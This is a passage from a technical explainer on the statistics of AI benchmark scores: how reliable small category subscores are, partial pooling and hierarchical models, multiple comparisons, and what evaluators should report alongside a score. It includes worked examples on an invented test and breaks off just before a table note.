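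Reliability grows with the number of items. If a test becomes k times as long, each test taker's true number of right answers grows k times, and the variance from real differences grows k² times. The variance from chance errors grows only k times. A test with reliability R has a share R of real variance and a share 1 − R of error variance, so the longer test has a reliability of

k²R / (k²R + k(1 − R)) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

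This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It also works for shorter tests, where k is less than 1, but it assumes that the items added or removed are comparable to the others.

Sinharay and Feinberg (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on subscores, apply the formula to a typical professional test whose items each have a reliability of 0.15. Ten such items have a reliability of 0.64, 30 have 0.84, 60 have 0.91 and 90 have 0.94. They argue that extending a test beyond 30 items is rarely worthwhile if it only has to produce a total score, and that the main justification for longer tests is to report reliable subscores. They compare this to the 2020 US census. A curve fitted to earlier censuses predicts the national total to within about 0.1% at almost no cost, so the $14.2 billion spent on the census pays for accurate numbers for small areas.

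Reliability depends on both the test and the group taking it. If a category has a reliability of 0.6 across a wide range of models, the same items have a reliability of only about 0.27 for a group whose true accuracies are half as spread out.

### When a category score beats the total

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) shows that a gap between two short category scores may not recur on a similar test. It uses results from several thousand people who took a US test for future elementary school teachers. From the mathematics and science questions, it builds three short tests of similar difficulty, each with ten questions per subject. On one of these tests, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, which most readers would take as a strength and a weakness. On each of the other two, only 68% of these 384 people scored higher in mathematics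 than in science.

Science scores on one short test had a correlation of 0.42 with science scores on another, and 0.50 with total scores on that other test. The total therefore predicted a person's science score better than the other science score did, even though half of the total came from mathematics.

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, developed guidelines for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. The main criterion is whether the observed category score predicts the true category score better than the observed total does. Without any results, the best guess for every test taker would be the average category score. Each predictor reduces the average squared error of that guess by some share. For the category score, this share equals its reliability. For the total score, it is

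(correlation between true category score and true total)² × reliability of the total.

A category score has added value if its reliability is larger than this number. Sinharay and colleagues calculated both shares for the full teacher test, which has 30 questions per subject, and for a weighted average of the two scores:

| Subject | Error removed by the subject score | By the total score | By a weighted average |
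|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Social studies | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| Science | 72% | 79% | 83% |

Only the mathematics score has added value. An imaginary candidate has 12 right answers in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and a total score slightly below average. The mathematics score predicts a true mathematics score of 13.1, the total predicts 18.3, and the weighted average predicts 14.4.

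The same calculation works for a benchmark. Suppose that, across many models, the 30 algebra items have a reliability of 0.60, the whole benchmark has a reliability of 0.95, and true algebra scores correlate at 0.90 with true totals. The total then removes 0.90² × 0.95, or 77%, of the error, compared with 60% for the algebra score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, algebra would need about 67 items to match the total. If the correlation were 0.70, the total would remove only 47%, and 30 algebra items would be enough to beat it.

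### How often real exams meet the criterion

Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied Haberman's method to data from 25 real testing programmes. Sinharay and colleagues report that 16 of the 25 tests had no subscore with added value, although several of them published subscores. The other nine averaged at least 24 items per subscore, but only some of their subscores had added value. In simulations, a subscore needed about 20 items and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores to add value.

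That correlation is between the true scores. Noise in either score lowers the observed correlation, so an analyst corrects for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. One fifth-grade test had 55 vocabulary items with a reliability of 0.85 and 18 comprehension items with a reliability of 0.59. The observed correlation was 0.65, and the corrected one is 0.65/√(0.85 × 0.59), or 0.92. Neither subscore had added value, so even 55 items can be too few to make a subscore useful when the test measures little besides one general ability.

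Subtests can be reliable and still measure largely the same ability. The subtests of the US military's entrance test have reliabilities of around 0.8, but Sinharay and Feinberg describe research in which every way of combining them ranked recruits almost identically. For another test, an expert committee identified seven areas of digital literacy, but an analysis of the results found only one underlying ability. Benchmark authors also choose category labels based on the content of the questions, so the labels alone are not evidence of separate skills.

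For planning a test, Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer a shortcut based on simulations:

value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test.

A subscore is worth reporting if the ratio is above 1. For a subscore with a reliability of 0.60, this means its correlation with the rest of the test has to be below 0.68. The equation is only a rough guide. For two of the paper's 12 example subscores, it gives values just below 1, while Haberman's method gives values just above 1.

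Haberman's method also needs enough test takers, because it uses estimated reliabilities and correlations, and the original rule ignores their sampling error. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, added significance tests to account for this error. The problem is more serious for AI benchmarks than for exams, because a benchmark may have results from a few dozen models instead of thousands of people.

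### The subjects of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) examined whether these areas measure separate abilities. They gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that don't include images, with one attempt per question. They kept the 29 models that gave usable answers to at least 95% of the questions, and removed 85 questions that all of these models got wrong. Average accuracy on the remaining 428 questions was 17%.

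Some areas in this subset are very small. Mathematics has 78 items, but physics has 26, chemistry 22 and engineering 18. The average model got only about two of the engineering items right. The split-half reliability of the whole set, which comes from comparing scores on two halves of the items, was 0.96. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 26 comparable items would have a reliability of about 0.59, and 18 would have about 0.50. These two estimates are rough, and they apply to a group that ranged from small open models to Claude Opus 4.7. Reliability would probably be lower in a comparison of only the leading models.

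To look for separate abilities, Sharma and colleagues first fitted a model in which each AI model has one general ability, θ. The probability of a right answer to an item is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They then calculated four statistics that should reveal any structure beyond this single ability. Because chance alone produces some apparent structure with 29 models, they also simulated hundreds of sets of results in which there was only one ability:

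| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | Simulations with a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in response patterns explained by subject labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 75% |
| Extra similarity of items in the same subject, in standard deviations | 0.016 | 0.006 | 65% |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Median correlation between model rankings in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6% |

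To calculate the variance in the first row, they recorded which of the 29 models got each item right and reduced these patterns to their three main dimensions. If chemistry were a separate skill, chemistry items should have similar patterns. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance, less than the 4.2% needed for significance. After allowing for general ability, items from the same subject were hardly more similar than items from different subjects.

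A negative result is informative only if the test would have found separate abilities. Sharma and colleagues therefore also simulated models with two or three abilities, each covering a group of subjects, and varied the correlation between the abilities. The ranges show how often each statistic detected them:

| Correlation between abilities | Subject labels | Similarity within subjects | Rankings |
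|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 26–37% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 55–72% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 72–87% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84–97% | 80–97% |

Clearly distinct abilities would almost certainly have shown up in the subject labels. Abilities with a correlation of 0.9 could easily have gone unnoticed.

The rankings, however, varied between subjects much more than a single ability predicts, with a p-value of about 0.006, or about 0.02 after correcting for the four statistics tried. Small categories don't explain this, because the simulated subjects had the same item counts as the real ones. A median correlation of 0.43 would be typical if the abilities had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, but then the subject labels should have been significant too.

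The simulations grouped the eight subjects into two or three abilities, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. If the subjects instead measured eight partly separate abilities, the correlation between every pair of subjects would be lower, and an analysis of three dimensions might miss much of that structure. Differences between models other than skill could also affect the results. For example, responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, which might hurt some models on long calculations.

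Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't support claims of distinct capabilities, though small differences remain possible. This is reasonable for the subject labels as a whole, but one model could still be unusually good at chemistry, and the changing rankings suggest that some models do have such strengths. The study covers only about a fifth of the benchmark, and its methods can't detect skills that cut across subjects, such as recalling facts and calculating.

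The result also depends on the comparison group. Mosolova and Seddah found that models are weak on popular culture questions that people find easy. An analysis of models alone could miss such a difference, because a weakness that all the models share doesn't change their ranking.

A generally better model can appear to have a particular strength because items differ in discrimination. With a single ability, the gap in log-odds between two models on an item is the item's discrimination, a, times the difference in their abilities. The median estimated discrimination was 2.63 for computer science items and 0.77 for engineering items, so a stronger model's lead in log-odds would be about 3.4 times as large on a typical computer science item as on a typical engineering item, even without any special skill in computer science. These estimates are imprecise with 29 models, but the order of the two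 subjects was stable.

### Partial pooling

If results in different categories are closely related, results from the rest of the test can help estimate performance in algebra. Partial pooling does this by combining each category's result with the overall result. The weighted average in the teacher test is one example, and the same approach works for the gap between two models.

For model A's lead over model B in algebra, the calculation has four steps:

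1. The observed lead in algebra is 20 points, with a standard error of 11.0 points.
2. The overall lead is 6 points. Suppose that A's true leads in different categories vary around 6 points with a standard deviation of 5 points.
3. The algebra result gets a weight equal to the variance between categories divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. This is 5²/(5² + 11.0²), or 0.17.
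4. The pooled estimate is the overall lead plus this share of the difference, 6 + 0.17 × 14, or about 8 points.

The uncertainty is √(1/(1/5² + 1/11.0²)), or about 4.5 points, so the 95% credible interval runs from about −0.5 to 17 points. This calculation treats the overall lead of 6 points as known exactly. Including the standard error of that lead would raise the uncertainty to almost 5 points.

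In Bayesian terms, the prior for the algebra lead is a normal distribution centred on 6 points. With 30 items, the prior has far more influence than the data. If algebra had 300 items and the same observed lead, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and the pooled estimate would be about 15.5 points.

The assumed spread of 5 points also matters a great deal:

| Assumed spread of true leads | Pooled algebra lead | Uncertainty | Chance that the algebra lead is above 6 points |
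|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.0 points | 0 points | 0% |
| 2 points | 6.5 points | 2.0 points | 59% |
| 5 points | 8.4 points | 4.5 points | 70% |
| 10 points | 12.4 points | 7.4 points | 81% |
| 20 points | 16.8 points | 9.6 points | 87% |
| Unlimited | 20.0 points | 11.0 points | 90% |

A spread of zero means complete pooling, where A's lead is the same in every category and the algebra result is ignored. An unlimited spread means no pooling, which gives the ordinary estimate from the algebra items alone.

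### Estimating the spread from all categories

The analyst can estimate the spread of the true leads from the other categories. The variance of the observed leads should be roughly the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so any excess over the average squared standard error is an estimate of the true variance.

Suppose the results of the invented test break down as follows. The last column uses a spread of 5 points:

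| Category | Items | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead | Standard error | Pooled lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 30 | 9 | 3 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| Geometry | 40 | 6 | 2 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Chemistry | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Physics | 50 | 7 | 3 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Biology | 50 | 6 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| History | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Law | 60 | 9 | 4 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
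| Economics | 60 | 8 | 3 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Programming | 60 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Reading | 60 | 6 | 6 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

The observed leads range from 0 to 20 points, with a variance of about 37. The average squared standard error is about 47, so chance alone would be expected to produce slightly more variation than was observed. The best single estimate of the true spread is therefore zero.

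Ten small categories can't measure the spread precisely. Any spread up to about 7 points fits these results reasonably well, but 20 points is too large to be possible. Treating the spread as certain to be zero would be a mistake, because it would imply that A's algebra lead is exactly its overall lead. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the possible spreads, giving more weight to those that fit the results better. If every spread is equally likely beforehand, the estimate of A's algebra lead is about 7 points, give or take 4.

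### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, estimates the overall result, the spread between categories and each category's value together from the same data. It can have further levels for subcategories, items and repeated runs.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework and software for analysing evaluation results, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For right-or-wrong items, their statistical models add up effects on the log-odds scale, such as one for the AI model and one for the subject area. The effects within a group come from a shared distribution, so the estimate for an area with little data also uses data from the other areas. Luettgau and colleagues argue that analysing each area separately leads to exaggerated claims about where one AI model beats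 another. They recommend the framework especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

The method takes more work than a paired standard error because the analyst has to choose the structure and the priors, then check that the software has found a stable solution. With few areas, the prior for the spread can strongly affect the results, as on the invented test. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest inferring a difference when two credible intervals don't overlap. This rule is too strict for the same reason as with confidence intervals, and the analyst can easily calculate an interval for the difference itself from the software's output.

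*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between AI models. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. NIST found a smaller benefit with closely related statistical models. When those models fitted the data well, they gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. They also rest on more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check.

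Results from many AI models can show how strongly scores in different subjects are related. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU items in 56 subjects. Half of the subjects have 173 items or fewer. The median correlation between models' scores in two subjects was 0.916, which suggests that a model's results in other subjects can add a lot of information about its accuracy in a small one.

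Their method estimates a separate ability for each AI model in each subject, together with a general ability that is as close as possible to all of the subject abilities. It penalizes large differences between the subject abilities. A tuning parameter sets the strength of the penalty, so it has a similar role to the assumed spread in partial pooling. In simulations, the method was more accurate than the alternatives.

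The high correlations may not hold among the best current models. About 98% of the models in the data are community versions of a few open models, and their sizes range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. When some models are much stronger than others in every subject, the correlations between subjects are all high. Among models of similar overall ability, differences between subjects would be a larger share of the variation, and borrowing as much information from other subjects could hide those differences.

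### Pooling instead of multiplicity corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that a hierarchical model usually makes corrections for multiple tests unnecessary. They say that in most applications true differences are never exactly zero, so finding a difference where none exists is less of a concern than getting its direction wrong or exaggerating its size. This is plausible for benchmarks, since two different models are unlikely to have exactly the same true accuracy in any category.

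A correction leaves each estimate where it is and widens its interval. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, and their differences shrink faster than the uncertainty does. If two categories have equal standard errors σ and the true values have a spread of τ, pooling divides the number of standard errors between them by

√(1 + σ²/τ²).

If each category score has a standard error of 11 points and the true scores have a spread of 5, pooling multiplies the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors by about 2.4. Two categories would then have to differ by 4.7 ordinary, unpooled standard errors of the difference to be significant. If the spread is much larger than the standard error, pooling changes almost nothing.

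Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations based on a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test, in eight schools. The estimated benefits ranged from −3 to 28 points, but their standard errors were between 9 and 18 points. In each of 1,000 simulations, they compared all 28 pairs of schools with ordinary intervals and with a hierarchical model:

| True spread | Method | Significant comparisons | Correct direction among these |
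|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Ordinary intervals | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Ordinary intervals | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, ordinary intervals produced at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model's findings were much more reliable but far fewer. Even with the larger spread, it identified the correct direction in only about 3% of comparisons, compared with about 10% for ordinary intervals.

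The argument depends on both the prior and the model of the data being correct, an assumption Gelman states in a later blog post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016). Pooling also can't account for choices that the analyst leaves out of the model, such as trying several category boundaries and keeping the one that gives the most striking result. In a 2014 post, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, Gelman admitted to spending a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons after all, and pointed to a paper on how they can cause trouble even without deliberate fishing for results.

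### Hiding a real exception

Partial pooling can give a wrong estimate for an unusual category. Suppose A's developer trained it intensively on algebra, and its true lead there is 25 points. With 30 items and an assumed spread of 5 points, the pooled estimate would average only about 9.5 points. A true lead of 25 points is almost impossible under the prior, so most of the observed lead is attributed to luck. With 300 items, the estimate would average about 19 points.

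Information from outside the test can improve the statistical model. If the developer is known to have focused on mathematics, the analyst can pull the algebra and geometry scores toward a separate average for mathematical categories. A prior with heavier tails than the normal distribution also helps, because it assumes that most categories are similar but allows for an occasional large exception. The analyst should make these choices before seeing the category results.

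Another method, developed by Wendy Yen for school tests in 1987, pools a category score with the overall result only if the two are consistent. If they differ significantly, the report gives the observed score unchanged. Sinharay and colleagues point out that this method assumes a single underlying ability, so it may be inaccurate exactly when subscores would be useful. The method also brings back the exaggeration from selecting results by significance. On the invented test, it would pool A's algebra score, since A's relative strength there is not significant.

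Pooled subscores usually predict performance on a new test of the same subject better than raw subscores do. Some researchers have questioned whether a pooled subscore is still a valid measure of its subject, since part of it comes from questions about other subjects, but Sinharay, Haberman and Wainer rejected this criticism in 2011. Someone choosing a model for algebra homework can therefore use the pooled lead of about 8 points as a forecast. The lead is much less useful for deciding whether A is especially good at algebra, because over 80% of its weight comes from the assumption that algebra resembles the other categories.

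## What to report beside a score

Most of the calculations so far need more than a percentage. A reader who knows only that model A scored 80% in algebra and model B 60% can't tell whether the category has 30 items or 3,000. Papers that introduce benchmarks often give scores for parts of the test, but few include any measure of uncertainty.

### Current practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build and report benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 using GPT-4o mini. A team of 29 experts selected 445 of these and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

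Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Far more gave scores for subsets of the benchmark, such as topics or difficulty levels, which the reviewers recorded in 363 of 454 entries (80%). Even if every paper that used these statistics also gave subset scores, about four fifths of the papers with subset scores would have compared results without uncertainty estimates or tests.

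These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so a reader usually can't find a missing detail in another organisation's report.

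Error bars have become more common in developers' charts, but their labels are often unclear. Arawjo gives several examples in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Google DeepMind reported standard errors for a multi-agent mathematics system. Scale AI, a data company, labelled its margins only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research group, labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the testing organisation METR.

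Anthropic labeled its error bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which, as Arawjo points out, doesn't specify whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. The words "within problems" suggest that the bootstrap resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the set of problems fixed. If so, the bars show how much the score would change if the model tried the same problems again, and they are too short to support a claim about how it would score on other, similar problems.

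An unlabeled margin can therefore mean at least three things. For a model scoring 70% on the cultural benchmark in the *Jais 3* report, it could be 1.3 points (the standard deviation between runs), 3.4 points (the standard error for similar questions) or 6.7 points (half the width of a 95% interval).

### What each detail is for

Each of these details allows a calculation that a percentage alone does not:

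| Detail | What a reader can do with it | Example from algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers and items | Calculate an interval for each score | 24 of 30 gives 63% to 91% |
| Number of independent sources | Allow for related items | Ten problems in three versions each would give about 55% to 93% |
| Runs per item | Avoid treating repeated answers as new items | Five runs would give 150 answers to the same 30 items |
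| Interval method and level | Check the interval or convert it to another level | The upper limit is 94% with the Wald formula and 91% with Wilson's |
| What the interval refers to | Decide whether it applies to new items | An interval for these 30 items says little about homework |
| Items only one model got right | Test the gap between the models | 9 to 3 gives p = 0.09 |
| Number of categories examined | Correct for multiple comparisons | Ten categories lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 |
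| Item-level results | Do all of this for any pair of models and any grouping | Compare A with a third model |

Readers who know how a report calculated its intervals can spot mistakes. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong items even for answers that could earn partial credit, which tends to make intervals too wide. The report's intervals for reading comprehension were probably too narrow, because it treated questions about the same passage as independent.

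Whether two models differ significantly can depend on what the interval estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, but not on similar questions in general.

NIST also shows that results from repeated runs can reveal differences between tasks that average scores don't. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with questions about simple tables and one on recognising invalid arguments. On the table task, the models' results varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than on the argument task. More runs would therefore help less on the table task, where it would be better to add questions.

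### What readers can calculate from the counts

For a single score, it is enough to report the number of right answers and the number of items. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The paper reports a 95% interval of 74% to 89% without naming a method. A reader can reproduce this interval from the two counts with the Wilson formula, which gives 74.5% to 89.1%. The Wald formula gives 76% to 90%.

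A percentage and an item count often work as well as the number of right answers, because readers can calculate that number from them. Only one number of right answers fits a percentage rounded to one decimal place if there are fewer than 1,000 items, or a whole percentage if there are fewer than 100.

The item count belongs beside the score because readers can't always infer it from the benchmark's name. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH to a result on MATH-500, a smaller version of that benchmark. With 500 items, the Wilson interval is 98.3% to 99.8%. A reader who assumed the full benchmark's 5,000 items would get 99.1% to 99.6%.

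Counts for each category can also show something that an overall score hides. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested ways to make language models better at judging answers. For each of 1,753 items, a model rated four answers and had to give the correct one the highest rating. One technique added a sentence about what matters in the item's category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics.

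When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer eight times, this sentence raised its overall accuracy from 82.7% to 83.4% but lowered its mathematics accuracy from 89.0% to 75.3%. The paper gives confidence intervals by category only for OpenAI's models, but it lists 183 mathematics items. Claude's percentages match 162 and 137 correct answers out of 182, so one item probably had no usable result.

The Wilson intervals are 84% to 93% without the sentence and 69% to 81% with it. Even an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.0005, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the same sentence raised mathematics accuracy from 74.9% to 79.2%. Lail and Markham conclude that the gains from their techniques carry over between the two companies' models. This is true of the overall scores, but someone who wants Claude to judge mathematics should probably leave the sentence out.

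### Why paired tests need item-level results

The number of items each model got right doesn't show which items those were, so *evalci* had to use an unpaired test for its nine models on MMLU. A report on two models can make a paired test possible by adding two numbers for each category, the number of items only model A got right and the number only model B got right. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so publishing the item-level results is simpler.

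Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, argue that releasing item-level data should be the default whenever it is legal and ethical. Every benchmark run already produces this data, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the total. To show that sharing is feasible, they built OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It includes the wording of each item, the model's settings and the answers, so researchers can also look for faulty items or check whether a category measures the skill it is named for.

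The main objections are the work involved and contamination, which happens when test questions end up in the training data of later models. Jiang and colleagues consider both manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly tested claims. ISED is more cautious and proposes holding back part of every benchmark, though it notes that only withholding a large share would reduce contamination substantially.

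The calculations in the table above don't require evaluators to publish the questions. *evalci* takes a table with one row per answer, listing the item number, model and score, and optionally the category and run. A column for the source would also allow a correction for related items. For the invented test, the file would have 1,000 rows and reveal none of the questions. Outsiders could use it to test any gap in scores, but not to check the quality of the questions.

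### Standard errors or 95% intervals

A chart can show uncertainty with bars that extend one standard error to either side of the score, or with 95% intervals, which are about twice as long. The shorter bars contain the true accuracy in only about 68% of repetitions. Arawjo argues that people treat them as almost certain to contain it, and recommends clearly labelled 95% intervals instead.

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, along with the number of items. This works well for large benchmarks, because readers can multiply the standard error by 1.96 to get the margin of a 95% interval, or combine it with another model's standard error to compare the two. Miller's suggested table for comparing two models also gives the difference, its 95% interval and the correlation between their scores. For small categories, counts of right answers are better, because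 a model that gets 30 out of 30 right would have a standard error of zero even though 30 items leave its accuracy uncertain.

In charts, both kinds of bar can mislead people who use them to compare models. The invented test has an example of each mistake:

| | One standard error | 95% Wilson interval | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test, A | 71–75% | 69–77% | |
| Whole test, B | 65–69% | 63–71% | p = 0.004 |
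| Algebra, A | 73–87% | 63–91% | |
| Algebra, B | 51–69% | 42–75% | p = 0.09 |

The gap is significant on the whole test but not in algebra, and checking whether the bars overlap doesn't reveal this. Both gaps look real with the shorter bars, which don't overlap in either comparison, but neither gap looks real with the 95% intervals, which overlap in both.

The correlation between the models' results explains the difference. Suppose two of the shorter bars are equally long and just touch. If the correlation is 0.5, as on the whole test, the gap has a p-value of 0.046, so checking whether the bars overlap happens to be a good test. If the results are uncorrelated, as they nearly are in algebra, the p-value is 0.16.

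Arawjo is right that 95% intervals are the safer choice for individual scores. For comparisons, it is better to draw the gap between the scores, with its 95% interval and a line at zero. Arawjo also suggests replacing bars with shading that fades between the limits of the 95% and 99.9% intervals, so that readers don't treat the end of a bar as a sharp boundary. People drew more accurate conclusions from charts with this kind of shading in experiments by Correll and Gleicher in 2014.

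### What to do with very small categories

Evaluators can report a small category's score with its confidence interval, mark the score as unreliable, merge the category with another, or leave it out. They can also write more items for the category.

In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) plans to combine several of these. The benchmark will test translation between English and two standard forms of Oshiwambo, a group of Bantu dialects spoken in Namibia and Angola. It will have 600 items and eleven labels for difficulties such as negation or politeness, with at least 30 items per label. Küpers enlarged the test because an internal version with 423 items had too few per label.

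Headline scores will come from 180 items that developers promise not to look at while building their systems. This leaves about nine items per label. Küpers calls the per-label scores "interpretive" and plans to publish them with confidence intervals and a warning footnote, but not to rank systems by them. The item-level outputs will also be public. To diagnose weaknesses, Küpers plans to use all 600 items, which gives each label 30 or 40.

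This is a sensible plan. Translations are scored on a scale, so nine items can give somewhat more information than nine right-or-wrong items. But if the items were scored right or wrong, a system would need to lead by at least five of the nine, or 56 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

Reserving items for a final test leaves fewer items in each category. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's items to adjust prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. This prevents evaluators from tuning the prompts to the items used for that score. On the invented test, the split would leave only six to nine algebra items for the reported score. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more.

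Lail and Markham report category scores on the full benchmark, where the smallest categories have 159 and 183 items and their 95% intervals extend about 6 to 8 points to either side. For two techniques that needed tuning, they used only a fifth of the items for the final test and gave no category scores. The two smallest categories would have had about 31 and 36 items in that test, with intervals extending up to 17 points to either side.

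Leaving out a small category prevents people from reading too much into its score, but it also stops them from combining its results with those of other studies. It avoids bias only if the rule for leaving categories out depends on the item count, as in OpenAI's chart that omitted points based on fewer than 50 sessions or users. If an evaluator drops small categories because their scores look odd, the remaining ones give a biased picture.

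Merging categories can make a comparison much more informative. On the invented test, algebra and geometry together have 70 items. A got 15 right that B got wrong, and B got 5 right that A got wrong. A's lead in mathematics is therefore 14 points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 26 and a p-value of 0.03, although neither category shows a significant lead on its own.

The evaluator has to decide on the merger before seeing the results. There are 45 ways to merge two of the ten categories, so someone who tries them all can easily find a significant lead by chance. Even a planned merger would not show that A is particularly strong in mathematics. A's lead there is 9.6 points larger than on the other 430 items, but the interval for this difference is −3 to 22 points, which includes zero.

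The best default is to publish the counts for every category, including tiny ones, and to flag categories below a size chosen in advance. Charts and summaries can then use larger categories that the evaluator defined before the test.

### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft guidance, released in January 2026 and open for comment until the end of March. One of its three parts covers the analysis and reporting of results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising results beyond their intended scope.

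The international network also recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It advises evaluators to keep full logs, to use power analysis to choose the number of items where possible, and to measure the parts of a broad skill separately. Measuring the parts separately produces more category scores, but the guidance doesn't explain how to tell a real strength from a chance result, because it leaves interpretation out of scope.

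ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and explains that they describe performance on similar questions, not just the ones on the test. It also asks evaluators to disclose the model's settings and any conflicts of interest. Its advice on comparing models is weaker. For scores of 83 and 87 out of 100, it suggests that overlapping intervals may mean there is no statistical reason to prefer either model. This is correct here only because a lead of four items is never significant. A larger lead could be significant even if the intervals overlapped.

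Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to justify the statistical power of their tests and to report uncertainty for all main scores. They add that confidence intervals may sometimes be too expensive to compute. That can be true if an evaluator wants to repeat a costly test many times, but a confidence interval for accuracy on similar items needs only the number of correct answers and the total number of items from a single run.

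### A model table

A report on the invented test could present the results like this, with each model's right answers added to the category counts used earlier for partial pooling:

| Category | Items | A right | B right | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 30 | 24 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 20 (−3 to 41) |
| Geometry | 40 | 28 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 10 (−5 to 24) |
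| Chemistry | 40 | 26 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 0 (−15 to 15) |
| Physics | 50 | 35 | 31 | 7 | 3 | 8 (−5 to 21) |
| Biology | 50 | 36 | 35 | 6 | 5 | 2 (−12 to 16) |
| History | 50 | 38 | 37 | 5 | 4 | 2 (−11 to 14) |
| Law | 60 | 43 | 38 | 9 | 4 | 8 (−4 to 20) |
| Economics | 60 | 45 | 40 | 8 | 3 | 8 (−3 to 19) |
| Programming | 60 | 46 | 42 | 8 | 4 | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Reading | 60 | 44 | 44 | 6 | 6 | 0 (−12 to 12) |
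| Whole test | 500 | 365 | 335 | 68 | 38 | 6 (2 to 10) |

A note below the table should supply the remaining details:

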